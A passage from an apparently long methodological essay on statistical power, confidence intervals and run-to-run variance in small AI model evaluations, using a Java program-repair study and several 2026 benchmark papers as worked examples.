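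Whether a sample is too small depends on the size of the effect. A study of 2,972 people reported that the most attractive parents had girls 56% of the time, against 48% for everyone else, with p = 0.015. Earlier research on the sex ratio of births suggested that any true difference would be well under one point. With this study's standard error of 3.3 points, an estimate had to be at least 6.5 points to be significant. If the true difference were a full point, a significant result would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the size of the difference eightfold on average.

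Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, found much the same in AI research when comparing ways to choose which frames of a long video to show a model before asking it a question. Choosing frames by relevance and adding a transcript beat evenly spaced frames by 6.5 points on 200 questions, but by 1.7 points on all 900. Chance may not explain the whole drop, because Lin had also developed the method on those 200 questions. To avoid that problem, a second check used random sets of 200 drawn from the 900. Relevant frames without a transcript gained 1.2 points on all 900 questions, but 35.8% of the random sets showed a difference in the opposite direction.

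Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, quotes Gelman as saying that he sees Type S and M error calculations as fundamentally rhetorical, a way to make a point about study design, and that he would not use them in practice. This surprised Lakens, because the 2014 article had recommended using them both before and after data collection.

In the table, ten discordant cases give an exaggeration ratio of 1.1 or 4.1 depending on the true advantage. Nobody knows the true advantage, so the ratio can't be used to correct a published result, but readers can still infer from it that a significant result probably overstates the difference. With six discordant cases, the only significant split is 6–0. If simple feedback really wins four discordant repairs in five, a study with six of them must either miss the difference or report 12 points when the true difference is about 7.

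### The smallest difference that 50 cases can detect

Researchers who can't guess the true effect can ask instead how large it would have to be. Let n be the number of cases, s the share that are discordant and δ the true difference between the two success rates. The standard error of the paired difference is then √((s − δ²)/n), which is the formula behind the paired interval for the Java repairs. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level needs an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to clear that line, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, so

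δ = 2.80 × √((s − δ²)/n).

Squaring both sides and solving for δ gives the minimum detectable effect:

δ = √(7.85 × s / (n + 7.85)).

With 50 cases, 20% of them discordant, it is √(1.57/57.85) = 0.165, or 16.5 points. The formula relies on a bell curve. The exact test gives slightly higher figures:

| Discordant cases out of 50 | Formula (points) | Exact test (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.5 | 16.7 |
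| 20 | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| 30 | 28.5 | 30.0 |

The smallest detectable difference rises with the number of discordant cases, even though these are the informative ones. When many cases change outcome between conditions, they change in both directions, and the difference has to stand out from more noise. When few change, a smaller difference is detectable, but only if nearly all of them favour the same condition. For six discordant cases to all favour the better condition 80% of the time, the long-run share favouring it must satisfy θ⁶ = 0.8, so θ is 96%.

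*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports minimum detectable effects for its own benchmark, which tests whether AI agents carry out requests only from people with the authority to make them. Each case is a pair of nearly identical requests, one authorised and one not, and a model passes if it acts on the authorised request and declines the other. Ten models attempted 45 cases of each of three kinds. With 45 cases, the minimum detectable effect is 18.5 points if ten are discordant and 42.4 points if all are.

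A small observed difference can reflect a lack of sensitivity even when many cases are discordant, so Siu and colleagues go too far in concluding that it means a small or absent effect. In one comparison, the model MiMo v2.5 Pro had 15 discordant cases, which split 8–7. The difference was 2.2 points, but their 95% interval runs from −13.3 to +20.0, so the model may have gained a good deal from the change.

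*JudgeSense* (2026) measures how much an AI grader's verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions. It draws the safer conclusion that a small estimate from an underpowered comparison is not evidence of a small effect. In 36 of its 87 usable comparisons, the minimum detectable effect was larger than the observed effect, so it bases its main claims on pooled data.

Comparing models on rare outcomes takes far more data. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the power of eight sets of safety tests to show that one model gives harmful answers 0.5% of the time and another 1%. Power ranges from 14.9% for a set of 250 prompts to 59.3% for one of 2,100. Reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model. Several of these sets are large enough for the easier task of showing that one model's harm rate stays below some limit.

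### How many cases a gap would need

The same equation also gives the number of cases required to detect a given difference:

N* = 7.85 × (s − δ²)/δ².

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, suggests computing N* for every gap that a leaderboard displays. Dividing the actual number of cases by N* gives the *resolution ratio*, q. If q is below 1, the benchmark is too small to detect a gap of that size reliably. For the Java repairs, with 50 programs in each comparison, the results are:

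| Errors | Comparison | Split | Programs needed | Resolution ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | Simple vs "human" | 6–0 | 58 | 0.87 |
| Logical | Test vs "human" | 5–1 | 139 | 0.36 |
| Logical | Simple vs test | 2–0 | 188 | 0.27 |
| Compilation | Compiler vs "human" | 8–0 | 41 | 1.21 |
| Compilation | Simple vs "human" | 7–0 | 48 | 1.04 |
| Compilation | Compiler vs simple | 2–1 | 1,170 | 0.04 |

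These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if each observed gap were the true one. If simple feedback's true advantage on logical errors is 6 points rather than 12, with the same share of discordant programs, the study needs about 254 programs instead of 58. For this reason, Gelman and Carlin advise planning with an effect size from other research, not the study's own estimate.

Large benchmarks have the same problem with small gaps. Kotawala compared five models on four question sets from a public leaderboard, which made 40 pairs, and 11 of them had a ratio below 1. These were all seven pairs separated by 2 points or less and four of the ten separated by 2 to 5 points, with none further apart. On one set of 10,042 questions, Gemma-7B led Llama-3-8B by 0.46 points. The discordant questions split 295–249, which gives p = 0.049 by the usual approximation and 0.054 by the exact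 test. Detecting that gap reliably would take about 20,000 questions.

Comparing models on the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed. On these 40 pairs, the usual unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired calculation.

The saving from pairing is easy to miscalculate. When two models' results have a correlation of 0.30, a study needs 1,028 shared cases to tell a 65% success rate from a 60% one with 80% power. A researcher with only an unpaired calculator might multiply its answer by 1 − 0.30. If the calculator returns 1,471 cases for each of two groups, the result is 1,030, which is nearly right. If it returns 736, which allows for noise in only one of the two rates, the result is 515, and a study of that size has a power of about 51%.

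Kotawala reports getting the lower figure from a standard textbook formula and from two popular programs, G*Power and the R package pwr. (The pwr figure is doubtful, because the package's function for comparing two proportions should return 1,471. The 736 probably comes from its function for a single proportion.) Kotawala attributes the lower figure to user error, not to a fault in the calculators, and doesn't claim that it has affected published work.

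### Power at the observed effect

Observed power, calculated by putting the difference a finished study found into these formulas, is just the p-value on another scale. For a test based on a bell curve, p = 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of 50%, p = 0.10 to 38% and p = 0.50 to 10%. The University of Virginia Library's *Post Hoc Power Calculations Are Not Useful* shows this with 2,000 simulated experiments, in which a large p-value always comes with low observed power. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, call using observed power to interpret a non-significant result "fundamentally flawed".

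Calculating power from the observed difference can also lead researchers to mistake evidence for an effect for evidence against one. Among non-significant results, those with the highest power calculated this way have p-values just above 0.05, where the evidence for an effect is strongest. Yet some researchers argue that a non-significant result from a study with high power shows that there is no effect.

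Kotawala acknowledges that the resolution ratio is open to the same objection. For a single pair, it equals the squared test statistic divided by 7.85, so it adds nothing to the p-value except a more intuitive scale. The green marks in Siu and colleagues' tables have a similar weakness. They identify the 127 of 136 significant results that are at least as large as the minimum detectable effect, but the calculation uses the number of discordant cases in the same result. Any result with six or more discordant cases that all favor the same model passes automatically, so the marks amount to a stricter significance threshold.

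None of this counts against a power calculation that takes its effect size from outside the study, or a minimum detectable effect based on the design. Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026), in *Memory Canonicalization*, use a minimum detectable effect to interpret a null result. They tested whether rewriting an AI system's stored notes makes different models interpret them alike. In one comparison the difference was 0.009, but the study could reliably detect only differences above about 0.033, or 2.8 standard errors. They conclude that they would need 10 to 15 times as much data, and don't treat the result as showing no effect.

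### When a few dozen cases are enough

Large effects do show up in small samples, as in the other half of the Java study, on programs that don't compile. Syntax errors made up 92% of the faults, and the compiler's message beat the "human" comment 8–0, a result that remained significant after Holm's correction. The overall test of all three kinds of feedback gives Q = 12.67 and p = 0.0018, about a tenth of the p-value for the logical errors.

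The published statistics again fit only one arrangement of the cases. The model repaired 39 programs under all three conditions and failed on two under all three. It repaired six with either the compiler's message or simple feedback, two with the compiler's message only, one with simple feedback only, and none with the "human" comment only.

The study had a good chance of detecting a difference as large as its 8–0 split. Suppose the compiler's message really does repair an extra 16% of programs and never fails on one that the "human" comment would have repaired. A study of 50 programs then has an 83% chance of finding at least six discordant programs, enough for significance in a single test, and a 71% chance of finding the seven it needs if it runs three tests.

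Siu and colleagues' 45 cases were also plenty to show their main finding. When they gave the models a list of what each user was allowed to do, the average pass rate on one kind of case rose from 4.9% to 51.8%, and the gain was significant for nine of the ten models. With the list, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 27 cases it had failed without it, and failed none that it had passed before.

Advocates of more data can fairly reply that researchers seldom know in advance that an effect will be this large. For many questions about feedback, such as whether a test report works better than a bare "the code is wrong", the difference may well be only a few points.

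### What more cases cost

Adding cases is sometimes too expensive, as with García-Carrasco and colleagues' control-software tasks, which took 84 runs each. Lalonde and colleagues cut their repeat of the Python experiments from five models to two because of the cost, and still needed more than 3,000 requests. They also had to finish the runs for one of those models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before it was retired, and nobody can add cases to those runs later.

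The Java study was limited instead by its supply of programs with trustworthy tests, since Lalonde and colleagues inspected all 50 converted test files by hand. Fifty repair attempts with the standard instructions cost about one Canadian cent, so at that price both arms of the 1,170-program comparison between the compiler's message and simple feedback would cost about 50 cents. When new cases are this hard to make, rerunning the old ones also adds some precision. In a worked example in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, repeated runs cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%.

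Researchers who can get more cases should decide how many before they look at the results. Suppose they test 50 cases, find p = 0.09, add another 50 and test all 100 together. Each test has a 5% false positive rate, but the chance that at least one gives a false positive is about 8%, and it grows with every further look. Some tests stay valid however often the researcher checks, but on Kotawala's largest benchmark they roughly doubled the number of cases required. It is often simpler to treat the first 50 cases as a pilot and run the planned test on a new, larger set, as Liu and colleagues did when they went from six gambles to twenty.

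## Do the usual formulas hold at a few dozen cases?

The minimum detectable effect and most of the intervals in the Java tables use a standard error multiplied by a number from the bell curve, usually 1.96. This is justified by the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results closely follows a bell curve, even when each result is only a pass or a failure. The theorem doesn't specify how many results are enough.

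*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the Anthropic paper whose advice Kuhn and Couch called myopic, bases every error bar on the central limit theorem (CLT). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) rejects this approach for test sets of fewer than a few hundred cases.

The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Miller applies the theorem to tests with "a large number of questions" and suggests at least 1,000 for new ones. But the worked examples include sets of 164 and 198 questions, and Miller gives no size below which the formula stops working. Bowyer and colleagues don't give an exact size either, because they think it depends too much on the data. They worry that the hardest tests are now small, such as a 15-problem mathematics competition or a set of 75 machine-learning contests.

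### Four intervals for one success rate

The *normal interval* is the observed rate plus or minus the usual margin of error. It has zero width when a model solves 0 of 20 cases, as it did when gpt-5.4 solved 15 of 15.

The *Wilson interval*, from 1927, uses the same bell curve with a different standard error. For each possible true rate θ, it takes the standard error that θ itself would produce, and it includes θ if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. For 0 of 20, the condition is

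θ ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/20).

Squaring both sides and dividing by θ gives θ ≤ 3.84 × (1 − θ)/20, so θ can be at most 3.84/23.84, or 16.1%.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval*, from 1934, uses exact probabilities instead of the bell curve. It excludes a possible true rate only if, at that rate, a result at least as low as the observed one, or at least as high, would have less than a 2.5% chance. For 0 of 20, the upper end is the rate θ at which 20 failures in a row have a 2.5% chance. Solving (1 − θ)²⁰ = 0.025 gives θ ≈ 16.8%.

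The *beta posterior* method is Bayesian and starts by treating every true rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After S successes and F failures, the plausibility of each rate follows a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1. The 95% interval is the range left after removing 2.5% of the area under that curve from each end.

Here are all four for simple feedback's 43 repairs out of 50 and for a model that solves none of 20 cases:

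| Method | 43 of 50 | 0 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.4% to 95.6% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 73.8% to 93.0% | 0% to 16.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 73.3% to 94.2% | 0% to 16.8% |
| Beta posterior | 73.7% to 93.0% | 0.1% to 16.1% |

For the 43 repairs, the choice of formula moves each end of the interval by no more than about three points. Wilson's interval is as wide as the normal one but is centered closer to 50%. Lalonde and colleagues' published intervals for the Java repairs match Wilson's. For 0 of 20, the normal interval is useless because it has zero width, even though a model with a true rate of 10% would fail all 20 cases about one time in eight.

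Bowyer and colleagues computed intervals for language models' scores on a 20-question test of tool use, in which the model spells out words with 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the normal intervals had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%. The same happened on the 15-problem mathematics competition.

### How often each interval contains the true rate

Measuring coverage requires knowing the true rate, which is unknown for a real model, so Bowyer and colleagues used simulated data. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 cases), which makes 80,000 in all. Then they counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate.

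At 100 cases, the 95% normal interval covered the true rate 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower in smaller sets. When all true rates are equally likely, so are all counts of successes. With three cases, the model therefore gets 0 or 3 right half the time. The interval then has zero width, so overall coverage can't exceed 50%. Working through every possible count for ten cases gives coverage of about 77%. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% at every size, while Clopper–Pearson covered the true rate more than 95% of the time and was wider as a result.

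The Bayesian method had an advantage in this experiment because it assumes that all rates are equally plausible, and the simulation chose the rates that way. When the two match, Bayesian intervals have the right average coverage by construction. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with true rates clustered around 50%, 83% or 17%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide at small sample sizes, which is the safer error, and the excess width shrank quickly with more data. Fixing the true rate at 50%, 80% or 95% gave similar results.

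Average coverage can still hide a bad case. For a given true rate, one can add up the exact probabilities of all the results whose interval contains it:

| Method | 50 cases, true rate 86% | 20 cases, true rate 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.6% | 63.9% |
| Wilson | 93.8% | 92.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 96.0% | 98.4% |
| Beta posterior | 93.8% | 92.5% |

Coverage is only 63.9% because a model with a true rate of 95% solves all 20 cases 36% of the time, and the normal interval then runs from 100% to 100%, which excludes the true rate. For the Java repairs, the normal interval is only slightly too narrow, so the choice of formula doesn't affect conclusions about the 86% result for simple feedback.

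Other simulations give similar results. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the normal interval's coverage was always below 95%, while the Wilson interval's was mostly within 2.5 points of 95%. The Wilson interval's worst coverage was 89%, with 11 cases and a true rate of 95%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) examines the common practice of running computer-use agents three times on each task set-up. The agents succeed nearly always or nearly never on many set-ups, and the normal interval covered the true rate only 25% of the time. The Wilson interval's coverage stayed near 95%, even with a single run.

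### The bootstrap doesn't help

Many researchers avoid formulas by using the *bootstrap*. With 50 cases, for example, they draw 50 at random from that set, allowing repeats, and compute the success rate. They repeat this thousands of times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The method is popular partly because it seems to need no assumption about bell curves.

The bootstrap is limited because it can only reuse what is in the sample. Every resample of 0 out of 20 is also 0 out of 20, so the interval has zero width, like the normal one. In the 6–0 comparison of simple with "human" feedback, no resample can contain a program that favours "human" feedback. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples for each data set and still found coverage well short of 95% at small sample sizes.

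In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested many more versions of the bootstrap on sets of 10 to 100 cases. Some of the data were synthetic, and some were small random samples from large benchmarks, with the score on the whole benchmark treated as the true score. On paired pass/fail data, no version reached 95% coverage, even at 100 cases. One version, which adds a little random noise to each resample, did reach it on graded scores, but its intervals became wider than necessary as the sets grew. Arawjo advises strongly against bootstrap intervals below 100 cases. Miller, who takes the other side of the dispute, also considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, because the formula already works when there are many questions.

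### Tests of a difference hold up well

The bell curve does much better when it serves to test whether two conditions differ. McNemar's original test divides the gap between the discordant counts b and c by its standard error when there is no difference,

z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

and calls the result significant if z is beyond ±1.96. The comparison by Fagerland and colleagues, which showed how cautious the exact test is, also covered this version. They enumerated every possible outcome, so their figures have no simulation noise.

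| Test | False positives, 10–30 cases | False positives, 35–60 cases | Highest rate in any setting | Cases needed to detect a 25-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve McNemar | 3.5% | 4.4% | 5.37% | 42 |
| Mid-p | 2.1% | 3.7% | 4.95% | 43 |
| Exact | 0.9% | 2.1% | 3.67% | 49 |

The middle columns are averages, and the last column assumes 80% power. The bell-curve test's false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 29% of settings, but never by much. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the test to anyone who accepts small, frequent violations of the 5% limit. They warn that their averages give a lot of weight to success rates near 0 and 100%, where every test's rate falls below 5%, so the rate in a typical study is probably closer to 5% than the table suggests.

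Kotawala calibrated five paired tests on simulated sets of 500 cases: these three, a continuity-corrected McNemar's test, and a test based on the bootstrap. All had false positive rates within 1.1 points of 5%. When the true difference was large enough to give 80% power in theory, the exact and continuity-corrected tests had a median power of 76% and the others 79%. At that size the choice of test hardly matters, and even the bootstrap works. The result doesn't extend to 50 cases, where the exact test is far more cautious.

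### Intervals for a difference are harder

A test has to be accurate only when the two conditions are equally good. The discordant cases then split evenly on average, and a bell curve approximates the variation around an even split quite well. An interval has to be accurate whatever the true difference is, including when nearly all the discordant cases fall on one side, as in the Java data.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated two models answering the same questions. Each model got a random true success rate, and the two were positively correlated in most runs, so they tended to succeed on the same questions. For each question, the simulation drew a pair of correlated, normally distributed scores, and a model passed if its score was above zero. At small sample sizes, the paired normal interval and the bootstrap both fell far short of their stated coverage for the difference between the models,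 but a Bayesian interval that modelled the correlation did not.

This overstates the problem for feedback studies. Two rates picked at random between 0 and 100% differ by 33 points on average, and only 19% of such pairs are within 10 points of each other. When Bowyer and colleagues instead gave both models the same true rate, the paired normal and Bayesian intervals had very similar coverage. The Bayesian interval's advantage grew with the gap between the rates. The experiment left out simple corrections to the normal interval, such as adding half a case to each outcome, so it shows that the plain formula is poor but not that a Bayesian interval is necessary.

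Arawjo did include such repairs. The best was an interval that Douglas Bonett and Robert Price published in 2012, which adds a whole case to each discordant count. Its coverage never fell below 90%, and it beat the Bayesian interval of Bowyer and colleagues on worst-case coverage and false positives. Another interval had better average coverage but fell to 80% in its worst setting. Arawjo used only 300 simulated data sets per setting, which gives each coverage figure a standard error of about 1.3 points. The lowest of many such figures will be a few points too low by chance, so the 90% probably slightly understates the true worst-case coverage, but the 80% is too low for chance to explain.

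The Java data suggest a direct check. Suppose that simple feedback repairs some extra programs and never loses one that "human" feedback would have repaired. The exact coverage of three paired intervals with 50 programs is then:

| True advantage | Plain formula | Half a case added to each outcome | Bonett–Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 80.7% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| 12 points | 93.5% | 94.4% | 94.4% |

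If the true advantage is 6 points, 19% of studies would find at most one discordant program, and the plain interval would then end below 6 points. The Bonett–Price interval and the half-case version fix most of this problem. For the observed 6–0 split, Bonett–Price gives 1 to 22 points and the half-case version gives 2 to 21.

The methods also differ in how easily they declare a difference. These are the smallest one-sided splits that count as one with 50 cases:

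| Test | Interval that excludes zero | Smallest split | Chance of such a split if the conditions are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve McNemar | Plain formula | 4–0 | 12.5% |
| Mid-p | Half a case added | 5–0 | 6.3% |
| Exact | Bonett–Price | 6–0 | 3.1% |

A paper that reports an exact test beside a plain paired interval can therefore contain conflicting results, with p = 0.125 next to an interval that excludes zero. Arawjo recommends Bonett–Price with the mid-p test. Those two disagree on a 5–0 split, so researchers who use both should state in advance which one decides. A 6–0 split counts as a difference under all six methods before any correction for multiple tests.

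### What is settled between 20 and 50 cases

Wilson's interval is the clear choice for a single success rate. It takes no extra work, never has zero width, and has coverage close to 95% in all of these simulations. The normal interval is tolerable at 50 cases if the rate is well away from 0 and 100%, but there is no reason to prefer it. For testing one paired difference, the evidence best supports the mid-p test.

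The best interval for a paired difference is less certain. The plain formula and the bootstrap can be ruled out, but the evidence for choosing between Bonett–Price and a Bayesian interval comes mostly from one noisy simulation and another that used the Bayesian method's own assumptions. A better simulation would use 20, 30, 40 and 50 cases, true differences from 0 to 20 points, and between 5% and 40% of cases discordant, with splits that range from even to completely one-sided. It would report the coverage in each setting, since an average can hide figures like the 80.7% above. The formulas wouldn't need random data, because 50 cases allow only 1,326 combinations of the two discordant counts and a computer can check them all, as Fagerland and colleagues did for tests.

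That simulation would still assume one attempt per condition on unrelated cases. Bowyer and colleagues also tested questions that come in related groups, such as several about one text. Miller proposes a standard error that allows for such groups, but its coverage was also too low with little data. Only a Bayesian model of the groups reached the right coverage, and in the main experiment its assumptions matched how the simulation generated the groups. Three runs of the same programming task form such a group, so Wilson's interval would be too narrow for the 15-run cells in García-Carrasco and colleagues' table.

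## Is the spread measured over repeated runs or over new cases?

Suppose a model attempts 30 cases five times each. It solves 16 cases every time, five cases four times, one case three times, one case twice and seven cases never. That makes 105 successes in 150 runs, or 70%. The data are invented, but real models behave much like this. A paper could print the result as 70% ± 1.9, ± 4.2, ± 7.5 or ± 14.6, and all four would be correct:

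| What stands after the "±" | Points | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error over runs | 1.9 | how far the five-run average may be off for these 30 cases |
| Standard deviation over runs | 4.2 | how much the score of a single run varies on these 30 cases |
| Standard error over cases | 7.5 | how far the average may be off for cases of this kind |
| 95% margin over cases | 14.6 | the same error, multiplied by 1.96 |

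Many papers don't say which one they mean. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports one coding agent's score on 500 tasks as 31.4% ± 1.0%, where the 1.0% is the standard deviation of ten runs, according to the caption. The standard error over cases is about 2 points for a single run, so a reader who took the 1.0% for that would be misled. Tables can also mix results from different numbers of runs. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) ranks AI agents on 107 planning problems, and one row averages three runs while the others show a single run.

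### Two sources of variance

Let pᵢ be the model's chance of solving case i, and m the average of these chances. A single run on a randomly chosen case succeeds with probability m, so its variance is m(1 − m). This splits into two parts:

m(1 − m) = average of (pᵢ − m)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

To check this, let q be the average of pᵢ². The first part, V_c, equals q − m² and the second, V_r, equals m − q, so they add up to m − m². V_c is the variance between cases, which is large when some cases are easy and others hard. V_r is the variance between runs of the same case, which is zero if the model always succeeds or always fails on each case.

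Averaging K runs of a case divides V_r by K but leaves V_c alone, because a hard case is still hard on the fifth attempt. Averaging over n cases divides both, so the variance of the final score is

(V_c + V_r/K) / n.

Both parts of the variance can be estimated from repeated runs. A case with S successes in K runs contributes (S/K) × (1 − S/K) × K/(K − 1) to the run variance. A case solved four times out of five contributes 0.20, and one solved two or three times contributes 0.30. In the example, the contributions add up to 1.6, and dividing by 30 cases gives V_r = 0.053. The total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so V_c = 0.157, about three quarters of the total.

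One run of the 30 cases has a standard error of √(0.21/30), or 8.4 points. Five runs lower it to 7.5, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 7.2. Running 150 different cases once each would give 3.7. Thirty cases run five times give about the same precision as 38 cases run once.

Treating repeats as cases also distorts tests. If a model gives the same answers on every run and the cases split 3–1 between two conditions, an exact test gives p = 0.625. Counting five runs of each case as separate cases makes the split 15–5 and lowers p to 0.041, although the four extra runs added no information.

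In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 recent programming problems five times each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Differences between problems accounted for a median of 74% of the variance. GPT-4.1 scored 59.6%, and the usual interval, which treats its 495 runs as independent, is 8.6 points wide. The correct interval is 18.2 points wide for new problems of this kind and 4.1 points wide for these 99. In simulations, the usual interval contained the true rate for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard could not be told apart.

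The control-software study by García-Carrasco and colleagues has the same structure, with five tasks run three times each. If its variance divides between tasks and repeated runs roughly as Zhou and colleagues found, each cell of 15 runs gives as much information as five to seven separate cases.

### Repeats help more when comparing two conditions

For a single score, unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14% in Zhou and colleagues' data. A paired comparison can gain much more, because pairing removes the variation in difficulty but none of the run noise. The variance of the average difference is

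(D_c + D_r/K) / n,

where D_c is how much the true effect of the condition varies from case to case, and D_r is the sum of the run variances under the two conditions.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured paired run noise and paired case noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models. Run noise was usually larger. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to cases was typically less than half of that due to runs. Between two versions of a model trained from the same starting point, it was about a sixth of that due to runs.

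Wang also found a simple rule of thumb. When two models answer the same questions once each, the standard error of their difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score:

SE(A − B) ≈ √(p(1 − p)/n).

Without pairing, it would be √2 times as large. Wang explains the rule with a model in which the chances pᵢ follow a U-shaped distribution, so most cases are either very easy or very hard. Run noise then makes up exactly half of a single score's variance. If two equally good models have the same pᵢ on every case, the case variance cancels and the run noise from the two models adds up to p(1 − p).

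Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models that each solve about half:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many runs averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many runs averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

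Pairing and averaging each help a little, and together they reduce the detectable difference to between a fifth and a third.

With 50 cases and a success rate of 80%, the rule gives a standard error of √(0.16/50), or 5.7 points, so a difference must reach about 11 points to be significant. The Java repairs succeeded 86% of the time with simple feedback and 74% with "human" feedback, an average of 80%, and the paired standard error computed from the data was 4.6 points. The rule's estimate was a little high there, perhaps because the comparison was between two messages to one model rather than two models.

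The rule fails on multiple-choice tests when models are close to guessing. The balance between run noise and case noise also depends on *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. On one test of reading code, run noise was the larger part at a temperature of 0.8 and case noise was the larger part at 0.2, although the total stayed about the same. This may explain part of the contrast with Zhou and colleagues, who used 0.3 and found that run noise made up only a quarter of a single score's variance.

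### How many discordant cases come from luck?

Two runs under the same condition disagree on case i with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the expected share of discordant cases is twice the run variance. In Zhou and colleagues' data, models with success rates between 81% and 87% had run variances of about 0.04 to 0.06. At those variances, fifty cases run twice under one condition would produce four to six discordant cases on average, and the comparison of simple with "human" feedback produced six.

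Rerunning a single condition might therefore have produced about as many discordant Java programs. Only their direction suggests a difference, since all six went the same way. The exact test already allows for discordance from run-to-run variation, so its p-value of 0.031 is valid with one run per condition.

Many individual results can change between runs even when the total score barely does. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), which tests whether faster or compressed versions of a model lose accuracy, ran an unchanged version of Llama 3.1 8B twice. No results changed on four of the six question sets, and three of 541 changed on an instruction-following test. On 5,000 mathematics problems, 328 results changed, 162 from right to wrong and 166 from wrong to right, so the score rose by only 0.08 percentage points.

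### How much scores move between identical runs

Agents that work through a task in many steps have more chances to diverge. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models, each in two agent programs and at two temperatures, ten times on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

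Runs differed even at temperature 0, which is supposed to make a model always choose its most likely next word. Rounding and the way servers group requests introduce small differences, and the standard deviation never fell when the temperature was set to 0. In one pair of runs, the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) were identical. Then one run went on to "search for" a piece of code and the other to "check" the source code. The first searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

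With 50 similar tasks instead of 500, all these figures grow by √10, or about 3.2:

| Spread of one agent's score | 500 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Median standard deviation over runs | 1.5 points | 4.7 points |
| Best minus worst of ten runs | 2.2 to 6.0 points | 7 to 19 points |

Two runs of the same agent on 50 tasks would typically differ by about 6.7 points, or three to four tasks, so a gain of that size from a new kind of feedback, measured with one run each, could easily come from run-to-run variation. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes about nine runs per agent on their 500 tasks. By the same formula, 50 tasks would need about four runs per condition to detect a 10-point difference and 15 to detect a 5-point one. These counts account only for variation between runs, so they apply only to those particular tasks.

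The scaling by √10 also assumes that luck on one case is independent of luck on another. Some luck is shared, for example when a provider changes a model between two runs or when two copies of a model are trained from different random starting points. Adding cases doesn't average out shared luck. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2018 study by Reimers and Gurevych in which comparing single scores from two identical systems gave a significant difference up to 26% of the time at the 0.05 level. When Lalonde and colleagues repeated the Python experiments with the original faulty programs and feedback, the eight success rates moved by 0.1 to 3.0 points, and some of that movement may also be shared luck.

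*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also describes a result from five tasks that nearly disappeared on repetition. In a single run, one configuration of a coding agent led another by an average of 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its lead of 0.300 on one task was more than enough to explain that average. Three new runs of each configuration gave an average lead of 0.0035, with no difference on the task that had shown the large gain. One unlucky baseline score had caused that gain.

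The analysis of the rerun is a good model for small studies. It averaged the three repeats into one score per task and configuration, so the test had five pairs, not 15. The test statistic was 2.41, below the critical value of 2.78 for five pairs. The critical value for 15 independent pairs is only 2.14, so counting repeats as cases could easily have produced a significant result. The conclusion applies only to those five tasks.

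*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measures the spread over repeated runs of a single task. AI agents had to improve a program that predicts which flights leave late. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, which was 71.5% for the starting code. Six pairings of an agent with a model each did the task 52 times. The median standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 1.07 points, larger than the 0.95-point gap between the best and worst pairings' averages.

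When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two pairings on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling two agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. Three runs still helped in getting a good program, since keeping the best rule-abiding result raised the typical score by 0.81 points.

### These cases, or cases like them?

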